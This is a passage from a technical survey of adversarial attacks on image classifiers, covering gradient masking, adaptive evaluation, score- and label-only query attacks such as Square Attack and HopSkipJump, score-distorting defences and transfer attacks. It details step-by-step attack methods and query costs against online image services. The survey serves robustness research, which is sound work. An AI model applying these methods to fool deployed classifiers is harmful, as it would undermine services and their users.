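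- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** White-box access includes everything that a black-box attacker can do.
- **An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.** Such an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a successful change always exists.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** If 100,000 random draws can hit an adversarial example, a search with a sense of direction should find one more easily.
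- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change that the smaller budget allows is also allowed under the larger one.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests defences that compress and decompress an image before passing it to an ImageNet classifier. The table compares a plain learned compressor with one trained to produce realistic-looking images, and gives accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

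| Attack | Plain compressor | Realistic compressor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73 | 61.72 |
| Black-box: images made against the classifier alone | 48.76 | 59.80 |
| PGD through the compressor | 78.84 | 35.88 |
| Identity as stand-in | 10.94 | 56.36 |
| Trained network as stand-in | 0.98 | 47.62 |

PGD had no effect on the plain compressor even though the attacker had all its weights, but an attacker who did not know the compressor existed cut accuracy by 30 points. The fifth sign also appeared in a longer test, with 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 images, where raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 78.92% to 77.84%. Räber and colleagues then replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers and got nearly the same results, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise.

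PGD through the real gradient was the strongest of the four attacks on the realistic compressor, as expected. Räber and colleagues conclude that the compressor's robustness is not an effect of gradient masking, but they needed many attack steps to measure it. On the 5,000 images, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 19.22% after 400.

Developers now use the five signs of gradient masking to defend their own work. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its method does not mask gradients because, among other things, attacks on it grow stronger with more steps. *Fluently Lying* (2026) makes a similar case for an object detector because white-box attacks had a large effect on it, while images made against other models had almost none. This reasoning is weaker than reasoning from a contradiction. A transfer attack may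 fail because the other models are too different, and the paper leaves attacks that query the detector to future work. Athalye and colleagues also warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masking.

### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied their remedies to nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it.

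| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Randomly dropped activations | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
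| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a purifier | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits, L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with examples from an earlier model | None found | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 15% |

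The L2 budgets in the table are scaled by the number of pixels, so they look much smaller than the usual 0.5.

Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken, including the two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy, and Defense-GAN as partially broken. They could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the other two. The developers of adversarial training with PGD had already run all five checks.

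The detector does not fit neatly in this group, because its developers proposed it more as a way to study adversarial examples than as a defence. Athalye and colleagues did not attack it directly, but they showed that it missed adversarial examples that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Several of the developers had also combined their method with adversarial training, and the table gives the figures without it. Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training produced a less robust model than adversarial training alone. The developers of the encoding reported 80% accuracy for the combined model. Their own results included a warning sign, since images made against an ordinary adversarially trained model cut this to 67%. The attack with the ramp cut it to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The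 combined model had trained on examples from an attack that masking had weakened, so it never learned to withstand strong attacks.

### Whether white-box robustness implies black-box robustness

Carlini and colleagues write that robustness in a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, reply that in machine learning this principle "does NOT always hold true", because gradient masking can stop white-box attacks while black-box attacks still succeed.

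White-box attacks include all black-box attacks, so the lowest robust accuracy over all white-box attacks can't be higher than the lowest over all black-box attacks. If the best possible white-box attack leaves a model with 60% robust accuracy, no black-box attack can reduce it further. This follows from the definitions, so it holds even when the model masks its gradients.

An evaluator, however, never runs every white-box attack, and accuracy under any one of them is only an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy. The plain compressor kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD but only 48.76% under the black-box attack. White-box robustness therefore guarantees black-box robustness only if it holds against the best possible attacker or is proved for all attacks.

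Mahmood and colleagues' experiments do not settle the general question. They trained surrogate models on the answers of nine defences and used these models to make adversarial examples. Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. The researchers ran no white-box attacks, but they mention earlier work in which stronger white-box attacks had already exposed weaknesses in four of the nine. Those four are poor counterexamples to the principle because they were not robust to white-box attackers.

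In practice the two groups give nearly the same advice. Carlini and colleagues tell developers to try at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that transfers from another model. If either outperforms the white-box gradient attack, they consider that strong evidence of gradient masking. They also recommend combining the attacks' results image by image, as AutoAttack does.

Black-box attacks can also fail against models that aren't robust. Carlini and colleagues found that most attacks that don't use gradients fail against randomised models, and a defence can distort the scores that some of these attacks rely on. A failed black-box attack is therefore no better evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack.

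### Adaptive attacks

The general answer to masking is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Standard attacks with their usual settings are not enough, because researchers developed and tuned them on earlier models. Carlini and colleagues advise the tester to ask why the defence might stop existing attacks, then change the loss, the gradient or the whole method accordingly. They also recommend trying any new attack on a model known to be weak, because if it fails there, its failure on a stronger model is not evidence of robustness.

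A remedy for masking can itself be too weak. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, re-examined purifiers from 2021 and 2022. One of them moves the image through 1,500 small random steps towards more typical images. Computing the exact gradient through so many steps normally takes too much memory, so earlier evaluations used an approximation on the backward pass. Du and colleagues stored only the intermediate images and recomputed each step when needed, which doubled the time but kept memory use constant.

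On a version of this purifier with smooth activation functions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 49.80% under attacks using the stand-in and 6.08% under attacks using the exact gradient. DiffPure adds noise to an image and uses a generative model to remove it. Its developers had reported 70.64% accuracy under attacks using approximate gradients, but accuracy was 42.75% with the exact gradient. Du and colleagues used 510 images, too few for fine comparisons but ample for gaps this large.

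They also found the opposite error, in which a careless test can make a randomised defence's robust accuracy look too low. Such a defence sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, and an attacker who stops at the first wrong answer counts that as a success. Judged over 50 runs per image, an earlier attack on DiffPure left 61.57% robust accuracy, whereas its developers had reported 46.88%.

Newer defences still fail in the same way. In April 2025 Räber and three co-authors proposed a defence that compresses an image repeatedly. By August they had reported in *Keep It Real* that its robustness came largely from masking, and that an attack with fewer iterations lowered its accuracy significantly. A similar error affects defences against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*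 (2026) found that developers had altered the gradients and then tested with fixed attacks, and that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered much more information.

Adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled work, which makes automation attractive. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them, and Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A modest form of automation is to search over settings. For compressors with an adjustable level of realism, Räber and colleagues tried the gradient from each level and kept the one that did the most damage, which lowered the realistic compressor's accuracy from 35.88% to 34.50%.

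A more ambitious approach gives the whole job to a language model. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can write attacks that break published image defences, and describes the task as hard but possible for the models of early 2025. If an agent fails to break a defence, the measured robustness is still only an upper limit. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no single procedure yet handles masking across all deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

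### What a black-box success reveals about the inside

A model's outputs alone usually reveal little about the internal causes of its failures. The clearest exception is when a black-box attack beats a gradient attack. A single adversarial example that the gradient attack missed proves that the gradient, as the attacker used it, did not lead to a reachable failure.

A black-box success alone shows only that the model fails. To infer that its gradients mislead, a tester also needs a failed white-box attack, and even both results together leave the cause open. The model may round its inputs, make random choices or produce enormous logits, or the tester may have chosen a bad step size. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because testers make correctable mistakes in applying them.

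Finding the cause of a misleading gradient requires white-box tests. The tester can count the zeros in the gradient, or can divide the logits by a constant, fix the random choices, or replace one operation on the backward pass and see whether the attack then works. If replacing a single operation makes the attack work, that operation very probably made the gradient misleading.

Even then, the tester has explained why the attack failed but not why the model fails. Removing the gradient masking from thermometer encoding showed that the network was no more robust than an ordinary one, but masking does not explain why ordinary networks are so vulnerable.

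## Attacks that see only scores or labels

An attacker without the model's weights sends it an image and uses the output to decide how to change the image for the next query. The main constraint is the number of queries, since a service may charge for each one, limit how many it accepts per minute, or block a user who sends thousands of nearly identical images.

### Estimating the gradient from score differences

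With scores, the attacker can measure each slope of the loss directly by raising one input value by a small amount h, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the two losses:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. For the four-pixel classifier, let L be the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit, which is −0.10 for the cat image. Raising the first pixel from 0.55 to 0.56 gives −0.11 and lowering it to 0.54 gives −0.09, so the slope is −0.02 ÷ 0.02 = −1. Eight queries give all four slopes. The same slopes can be computed if a service returns probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

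The cost is two queries per input value:

| Colour image | Input values | Queries for one gradient | Queries for 20 steps of projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 122,880 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 301,056 | 6,021,120 |
| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 536,406 | 10,728,120 |

An attacker who compares each raised copy with the unchanged image needs only about half as many queries, but estimates the slopes less accurately. *ZOO* (2017) used the central differences above and noted that one pass through a large network takes tens of milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds per pass, a single gradient for the largest image in the table takes three hours. To avoid this delay, *ZOO* estimated the slopes of a small batch of pixels, updated those pixels, and moved on to another batch.

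Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved far more by changing all the pixels at once. They add a faint pattern of random noise u to the image, subtract the same pattern from another copy, and compare the two scores. If adding the pattern raises the loss, the gradient points partly along it. Averaging over n patterns gives

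g ≈ (1/2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The attack then takes an ordinary projected gradient step with this estimate and starts again from the new image.

The gradient estimate is rough. With 50 patterns on a CIFAR-10 image, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about 0.13, so a step along it raises the loss about 13% as fast as a step of the same L2 length along the true gradient. But the estimate uses 100 queries instead of 6,144, so an attack can take about 60 rough steps with the queries needed for one exact step.

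Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on an ImageNet classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The attack had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label. With all the scores, it succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by central differences. Success fell to 93.6% with only the top class and its score, with a median of 49,624 queries, and to 90% with only the top label, with a median of 2.7 million. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, the median attack takes about six minutes per image with all the scores and 25 hours with only the top label.

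Gradient estimation fails when small changes to the image don't change the returned scores. Raising one pixel of the cat image by 0.0001, the step used in *ZOO*, changes the probability by about 0.000025, so a service that rounds probabilities to two decimal places returns the same value. The method is also vulnerable to gradient masking, because it estimates the same gradient that masking has made useless.

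### Random search with squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It makes a random change to the input, keeps the change if it helps the attack and discards it otherwise. AutoAttack uses Square Attack as its black-box component.

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel. The attacker uses the model's scores to compute the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. The attacker then picks a random square, chooses a new sign for each colour channel inside it, and sends the result to the model. If the margin falls, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise goes back to the previous image. Each try uses one query. With a limit of 10,000 queries on a 224-pixel-wide image, the squares shrink from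 50 pixels wide to 3 during the search.

The shape of the changed region matters because many image networks begin by sliding small filters over the picture, and a filter can respond most strongly when every pixel it covers has changed. A 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete positions for a 3-by-3 filter, while a 4-by-9 rectangle of the same area contains 14 and a 2-by-18 strip contains none. On an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, changing squares with independent signs took 153, and changing squares with a single sign per channel took 73.

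These figures show that squares help, but they do not prove that the filters are the reason. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Square Attack still succeeded on 97.90% of images within 1,000 queries against a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into 16-pixel patches instead of sliding small filters across it.

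The next table compares Square Attack with Bandits, a gradient-estimation method that reuses information from earlier steps. Any wrong label counted as a success, and each attack had an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image.

| ImageNet model | Bandits: failures | Bandits: mean queries | Square Attack: failures | Square Attack: mean queries | Square Attack: median queries |
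|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 query means the initial stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. A query attack can therefore reveal a specific weakness, here to fine vertical stripes, but it cannot locate the units that respond to them.

Random search also works on some models whose gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a handwritten-digit classifier trained against L-infinity attacks and tested it under an L2 budget of 2.5. Its accuracy was 36.0% under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts and 2.4% under one run of Square Attack, which uses random search. Under three other black-box attacks, its accuracy was 32.4%, 75.8% and, for SignHunter, 94.9%. With an L2 budget, SignHunter tries only the corners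 of a small box inside the permitted region, so an evaluator who ran it alone would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

Square Attack needs the most queries on models that are actually robust. To match the best white-box attacks on the adversarially trained digit models, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. This lowered robust accuracy to 88.25% on one model, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack, and to 92.58% on another, compared with 93.33%.

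### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

When a service returns only a label, most small changes to the input have no visible effect. HopSkipJump (Chen et al.) works at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch the label.

1. Start from an image that the model gets wrong. If any wrong label will do, blend the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. If the attack needs a particular label, start from a photograph of that class.
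2. Move towards the original by repeated halving until the image lies just on the wrong side of the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image under the L2 distance, this takes 18 queries.
3. Send a batch of copies of this image, each with a different tiny random change. Score a copy +1 if the model still gets it wrong and −1 if the original label has returned. The average of the changes, weighted by these scores, estimates the direction that leads most directly away from the original class.
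4. Take a step in that direction. If the label returns to the original one, halve the step and try again.
5. Go back to step 2 from the new image.

The formula for step 3 is

v ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵦ) · uᵦ

where B is the number of copies, uᵦ is a random direction, δ is the size of the tiny change, and φ is the +1 or −1. At a point exactly on a smooth boundary, and for a small enough δ, φ is the sign that a difference in scores would have had. Labels can therefore stand in for scores there, but only there. Far from the boundary all the copies return the same label and the average is pure noise. Chen and colleagues start with 100 copies and increase the number with the square root of the iteration count, so the first 25 iterations use about 8,600 queries on this step.

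HopSkipJump looks for the smallest successful change, so its results are distances. The table gives median L2 distances for ordinary ResNets. "Any" means that any wrong label counted, and "chosen" means that the attack had to produce one particular label.

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
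| ImageNet, any | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a label-only attacker with 5,000 queries can fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on most images. When the attacker chose the wrong label, the white-box attack that Chen and colleagues used for comparison changed images by an average L2 distance of 0.33. Their label-only attack, HopSkipJump, needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries to come close to that.

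The method had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of reaching a chosen label to the starting photograph, which can leave the search stuck at a part of the boundary far from the original image. One defence they tested adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote on their labels, so the label near the boundary can change from one query to the next. This made the halving in step 2 unstable, and they had to accept a less exact position. They also note that a service could hinder all such attacks by limiting queries near the boundary, or by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low.

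### Distance to the boundary and its shape

A label-only attack finds a point on the boundary, so its result gives some information about the boundary's geometry. In *RoBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the kinds of information that black-box and white-box attacks provide. They tested 16 ImageNet models with a fast white-box attack and a label-only attack limited to 5,000 queries per image.

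Their measure is the half-distortion, the amount of change that cuts a model's accuracy in half. They found that accuracy falls with distortion D approximately as

accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) · e^(−λD)

where λ is a constant for each model and attack, so the half-distortion is ln 2 ÷ λ, by analogy with the half-life of a radioactive substance. Distortion is the root mean square change per value, on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing 1% of the values by one brightness step gives a distortion of 0.1. Some of their results are:

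| Model | White-box half-distortion | Label-only half-distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |
| SEResNeXt50 | 0.12 | 5.01 | 42 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 2.56 | 9.88 | 4 |

On average the label-only attack needed about 20 times as much distortion as the white-box attack. Maho and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the two measures, so models that did better against one attack tended to do worse against the other. AlexNet and SEResNeXt50 show the pattern. They suggest that white-box robustness reflects how close natural images are to the boundary, while black-box robustness reflects how complex the boundary is. (Their conclusion swaps the two, apparently by mistake.)

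The negative correlation is weak, about −0.2 in the published figures for the 14 models trained without adversarial examples. Adding an EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples brings it close to zero, and adding the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which does best on both measures, makes it positive, at about 0.9. The safer conclusion is that one measure predicts the other poorly among ordinarily trained models.

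Adversarial training can test the geometric reading, because earlier work had found that it makes the boundary flatter as well as more distant. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai argued in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (2021) that a flatter boundary should help attacks that estimate its direction from labels, since the direction measured at one point then holds over a wider area. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Under the white-box attack DeepFool, the typical L2 change needed to fool the model rose from 0.209 to 3.618, a gain of about 17 times. The gain was smaller under HopSkipJump and two other label-only attacks, and it grew with the number of queries.

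The robust network was still harder to fool at every query budget tested. Adversarial training made label-only attacks easier only relative to white-box attacks. Maho and colleagues found the same pattern, with a gain of about 26 times against the white-box attack and 3.6 times against the label-only one.

A smaller gain could also arise without any change in the boundary's shape. Suppose a label-only search with a limited number of queries always ended 2.67 units beyond the true distance, which is the gap for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table. Moving the boundary from 0.10 to 2.56 units away would then raise the label-only result from 2.77 to 5.23, a factor of only 1.9. Two other results from Rahmati and colleagues are better evidence that flatness matters. GeoDA, a label-only attack that assumes a nearly flat boundary, did about as well as HopSkipJump on the ordinary network but much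 better on the robust one. DeepFool, which treats the network as linear at each step, needed a median of two steps on the robust network and four on the ordinary one.

These findings support part of the geometric reading. A boundary that is farther away but flatter should narrow the gap between the two attacks, and the ratio between their figures did fall from 28 to 4. But the label-only figure rose from 2.77 to 9.88 on the flatter model, when it should have fallen if it measured only complexity. It therefore reflects both distance and the difficulty of the search. The ratio is a better guide to that difficulty, though it also depends on which label-only attack the tester chose and how many queries the attack could make.

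### Defences that distort the returned scores

A service can make the search harder without changing the classifier by altering the scores it returns while keeping the top label the same. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes a 2022 defence called AAA, which divides the margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each. When a change lowers the true margin from 10 to 8, the attacker sees it rise from 8 to 10, so Square Attack rejects a change that would have helped. An attacker who suspects this can simply accept changes that appear to raise the margin.

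Dashed Line Defense blocks this remedy by dividing each interval into narrow strips. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in one strip and rises in the next. With Fu and colleagues' settings, true margins of 10, 9.5 and 9 are reported as 6.6, 6.75 and 9.9. Once an attack has reached 10, every small improvement therefore raises the reported margin, and the attack can escape only by cutting the true margin below 6 in one step. Reversing the direction helps only briefly, because the slope changes again in the next strip.

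Fu and colleagues tested RegNet-Y, an ImageNet network, with four versions of Square Attack, each limited to 2,500 queries. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Reverses direction whenever it stalls | 6.9 | 17.5 | 77.7 |
| Accepts a worse image with a fixed probability | 32.4 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
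| Accepts worse images less and less often | 61.5 | 68.5 | 66.3 |

The defence's reported worst-case accuracy is 66.3%. However, the attack that produced this figure left even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, while the ordinary attack cut that network to 3.1%, so the 66.3% is weak evidence of robustness.

Javeri and colleagues' Gradient Confusion Defense alters the probabilities returned for each query. It uses the network's derivatives to find probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change in the probabilities. On ImageNet images, the two gradients were often about 50 degrees apart. With an error of that size, an attacker testing very small random changes misjudges whether a change helped about 28% of the time (50 ÷ 180).

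On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence lowered the success rate of Square Attack under the L2 distance from 87.76% to 4.15%. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer. The better one succeeded on 30.12% of images, below the 33.83% that the ordinary L-infinity Square Attack achieved on the same network. One of the adaptive attacks averages repeated answers to the same query, which cannot help because the defence always gives the same answer to the same image.

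Neither defence moves the decision boundary, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. The labels stay the same, so every image that fooled the undefended RegNet-Y still fools the defended one. The defended network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 3.1%, not 76.4%. An attack that needs only labels, such as HopSkipJump, would proceed exactly as before, but neither set of experiments includes one. The defences may still be useful to a company whose attackers rely on scores and have few queries. However, the higher accuracy is as misleading about the classifier as the accuracy that a masked gradient produces in a white-box test.

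Distorted scores also affect honest users. Javeri and colleagues' defence changed the probabilities for each image by a total of 0.58 on average, measured on 1,000 ImageNet images. This was more than any of the four other defences they measured. A customer who uses the probabilities to decide when to trust the model would get worse information.

### Comparing query attacks fairly

The number of queries allowed can decide which attack looks best. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Opt did better than Boundary Attack, an older label-only method, after 5,000 queries, with a median L2 distance of 13.91 against 31.95. After 20,000 queries Boundary Attack did better, with 2.71 against 5.26. Different limits also make results hard to compare across papers, and a defence that only slows attacks down looks best under the smallest limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per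 image in their main tests, Fu and colleagues 2,500 and Javeri and colleagues 1,000.

Average query counts can also mislead, because researchers usually calculate them only from successful attacks. In L2 attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and another attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many harder images. On the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. In a more extreme case, Gradient Confusion Defense cut Square Attack's average from 466 queries to 21, but only because the attack succeeded on a few easy images and failed on the rest.

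Attackers in different experiments may also start with different knowledge. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. When they gave an older attack a surrogate model too, the newer attack lost its claimed advantage. Query counts leave out the computation needed to train a surrogate, which Andriushchenko and colleagues note is particularly high for ImageNet.

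Local computing time matters even when attacks make the same number of queries or none. Suya and colleagues found that evaluations of surrogate-based attacks usually give each attack the same number of iterations, although some iterations take much longer than others. Given equal time, some attacks could run more iterations and succeeded more often. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks by their success within a given time, which is what a real attacker would normally care about.

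Attacks usually produce continuous values, but saving them as an ordinary image file rounds them. Maho and colleagues call it a mistake to ignore this, since a real attacker sends an image, not the continuous values inside the model. HopSkipJump's median L2 distance of 0.84 on ImageNet is about 0.55 of one brightness step per value, and rounding can shift each value by up to half a step. Some adversarial examples that small may stop working once they are saved. Maho and colleagues got better results from their black-box attacks when they rounded the image at every step of the search, so that the search could correct for the rounding.

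## Attacks built on a different model

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack, usually projected gradient descent, on a surrogate model and sends the resulting image to the tested model. The surrogate is often a public network trained on similar images, but an attacker who can query the tested model may instead train a surrogate on its outputs.

The four-pixel classifier shows how an attack can transfer between models with different weights. Suppose it is the surrogate, and the tested model's "cat" logit is 1.5 times the first pixel plus half the third, while its "dog" logit is half the second plus 1.5 times the fourth. Both models produce the same logits for the cat image, and also for its sign-attack version, in which every pixel is changed by 0.03. The tested model's answer therefore also switches from "cat" to "dog". The attack transfers because it uses only the signs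 of the slopes, which are the same in both models.

### What raises the transfer rate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the L-infinity budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 altered images that each model got wrong. VGG-16 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

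| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 |
| OPS, which combines many transformations and random changes | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

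The plain ten-step attack fooled the surrogate on nearly every image and the one-step attack on only half, but the one-step attack transferred better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that other models do not share.

Most methods for raising the transfer rate make the attack depend less on the details of the model it was built on. Momentum adds a share of the earlier gradients to the current one, which steadies the direction of the search. Input variation computes the gradient on resized, shifted or rotated copies of the image, so the change has to work on all of them. An ensemble attack builds the change against several models at once. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and three other filter-based networks together, the momentum attack's success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3%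 on Swin.

Published transfer rates depend on whether the surrogate is counted among the targets. Wang and colleagues count it, and their average of 27.7% for the plain ten-step attack falls to 21.7% over the 12 other models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of about 180 models, leaves the surrogates out. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks transfer worse than an older one, and they blame comparisons that left out strong baselines.

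### Robust targets and robust surrogates

Most transfer studies have used large budgets and undefended targets. In *RobustBlack* (2024, since revised), Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy ran 13 well-known black-box attacks on ImageNet models at the standard budget of 4/255. They report eight defences in the abstract, and their main comparison covers nine robust models from RobustBench. They count an attack as successful if it changes the model's prediction.

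Three of the strongest attacks build on surrogates with ordinary training. LGV trains its surrogate further to collect many slightly different versions of it. BASES combines ten surrogates and uses the tested model's answers to adjust their weights. TREMBA trains an image-altering network on four surrogates and then uses queries to search among the changes that it can produce. Their success rates in per cent were:

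| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11 | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| BASES | 81.08 | 2.83 | 1.26 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 | 3.56 | 1.25 |

Swin-L was the most robust of the nine models under AutoAttack, but even the ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a simple method from 2020, stopped nearly all of the transferred examples. The ResNet-50 still had adversarial examples. AutoAttack, with white-box access, succeeded on 43.84% of images, and Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, succeeded on 16.05%. An evaluator who ran only transfer attacks would have greatly overestimated the ResNet-50's robustness.

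Djilani and colleagues' results only roughly support their suggestion that robustness to white-box attacks can stand in for robustness to black-box ones. The model ranked second under AutoAttack combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and it did worse than models with plain adversarial training against seven of the black-box attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks built on ordinary surrogate models also work against its ordinary network.

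Replacing the ordinary surrogates with robust ones raised success against robust targets by a little over 6 percentage points on average. On Swin-L, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of GHOST, an attack that randomly varies its surrogate, rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch lowered success by about 35 points on average, and BASES fell from 81.08% to 17.94%.

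The BASES result may overstate the effect of matching robustness, because its new surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller model of the same design from the same developers as Swin-L. GHOST used a robust surrogate of a quite different design, so its improvement is better evidence of that effect. Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across different designs and sizes.

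*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports partly different results. In its tests on 2,000 ImageNet images, adversarial examples made on adversarially trained surrogates reduced accuracy more than those made on ordinary surrogates, whether or not the target was robust. It used a different attack and a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the earlier study's. The larger budget may let an attack on a robust model alter the image enough to mislead any model, but neither study tests this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the usual test with a single non-robust ResNet-50 can overestimate how well an attack transfers, because a high transfer rate may come from the choice of surrogate. An evaluator who does not know how the target was trained should therefore try both ordinary and robust surrogates.

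### What a successful transfer proves

A transferred adversarial example shows that the tested model fails on an image and shares a weakness with the model used to build the attack, since the same change fools both.

The evidence that two models share a weakness is less convincing when any wrong label counts as a success, because a large change may simply ruin the image. It is even less convincing when the count includes images that the model already got wrong. Wang and colleagues include these images, and nearly every attack in their comparison scored about 40% or more on an adversarially trained model, probably because of the model's ordinary mistakes.

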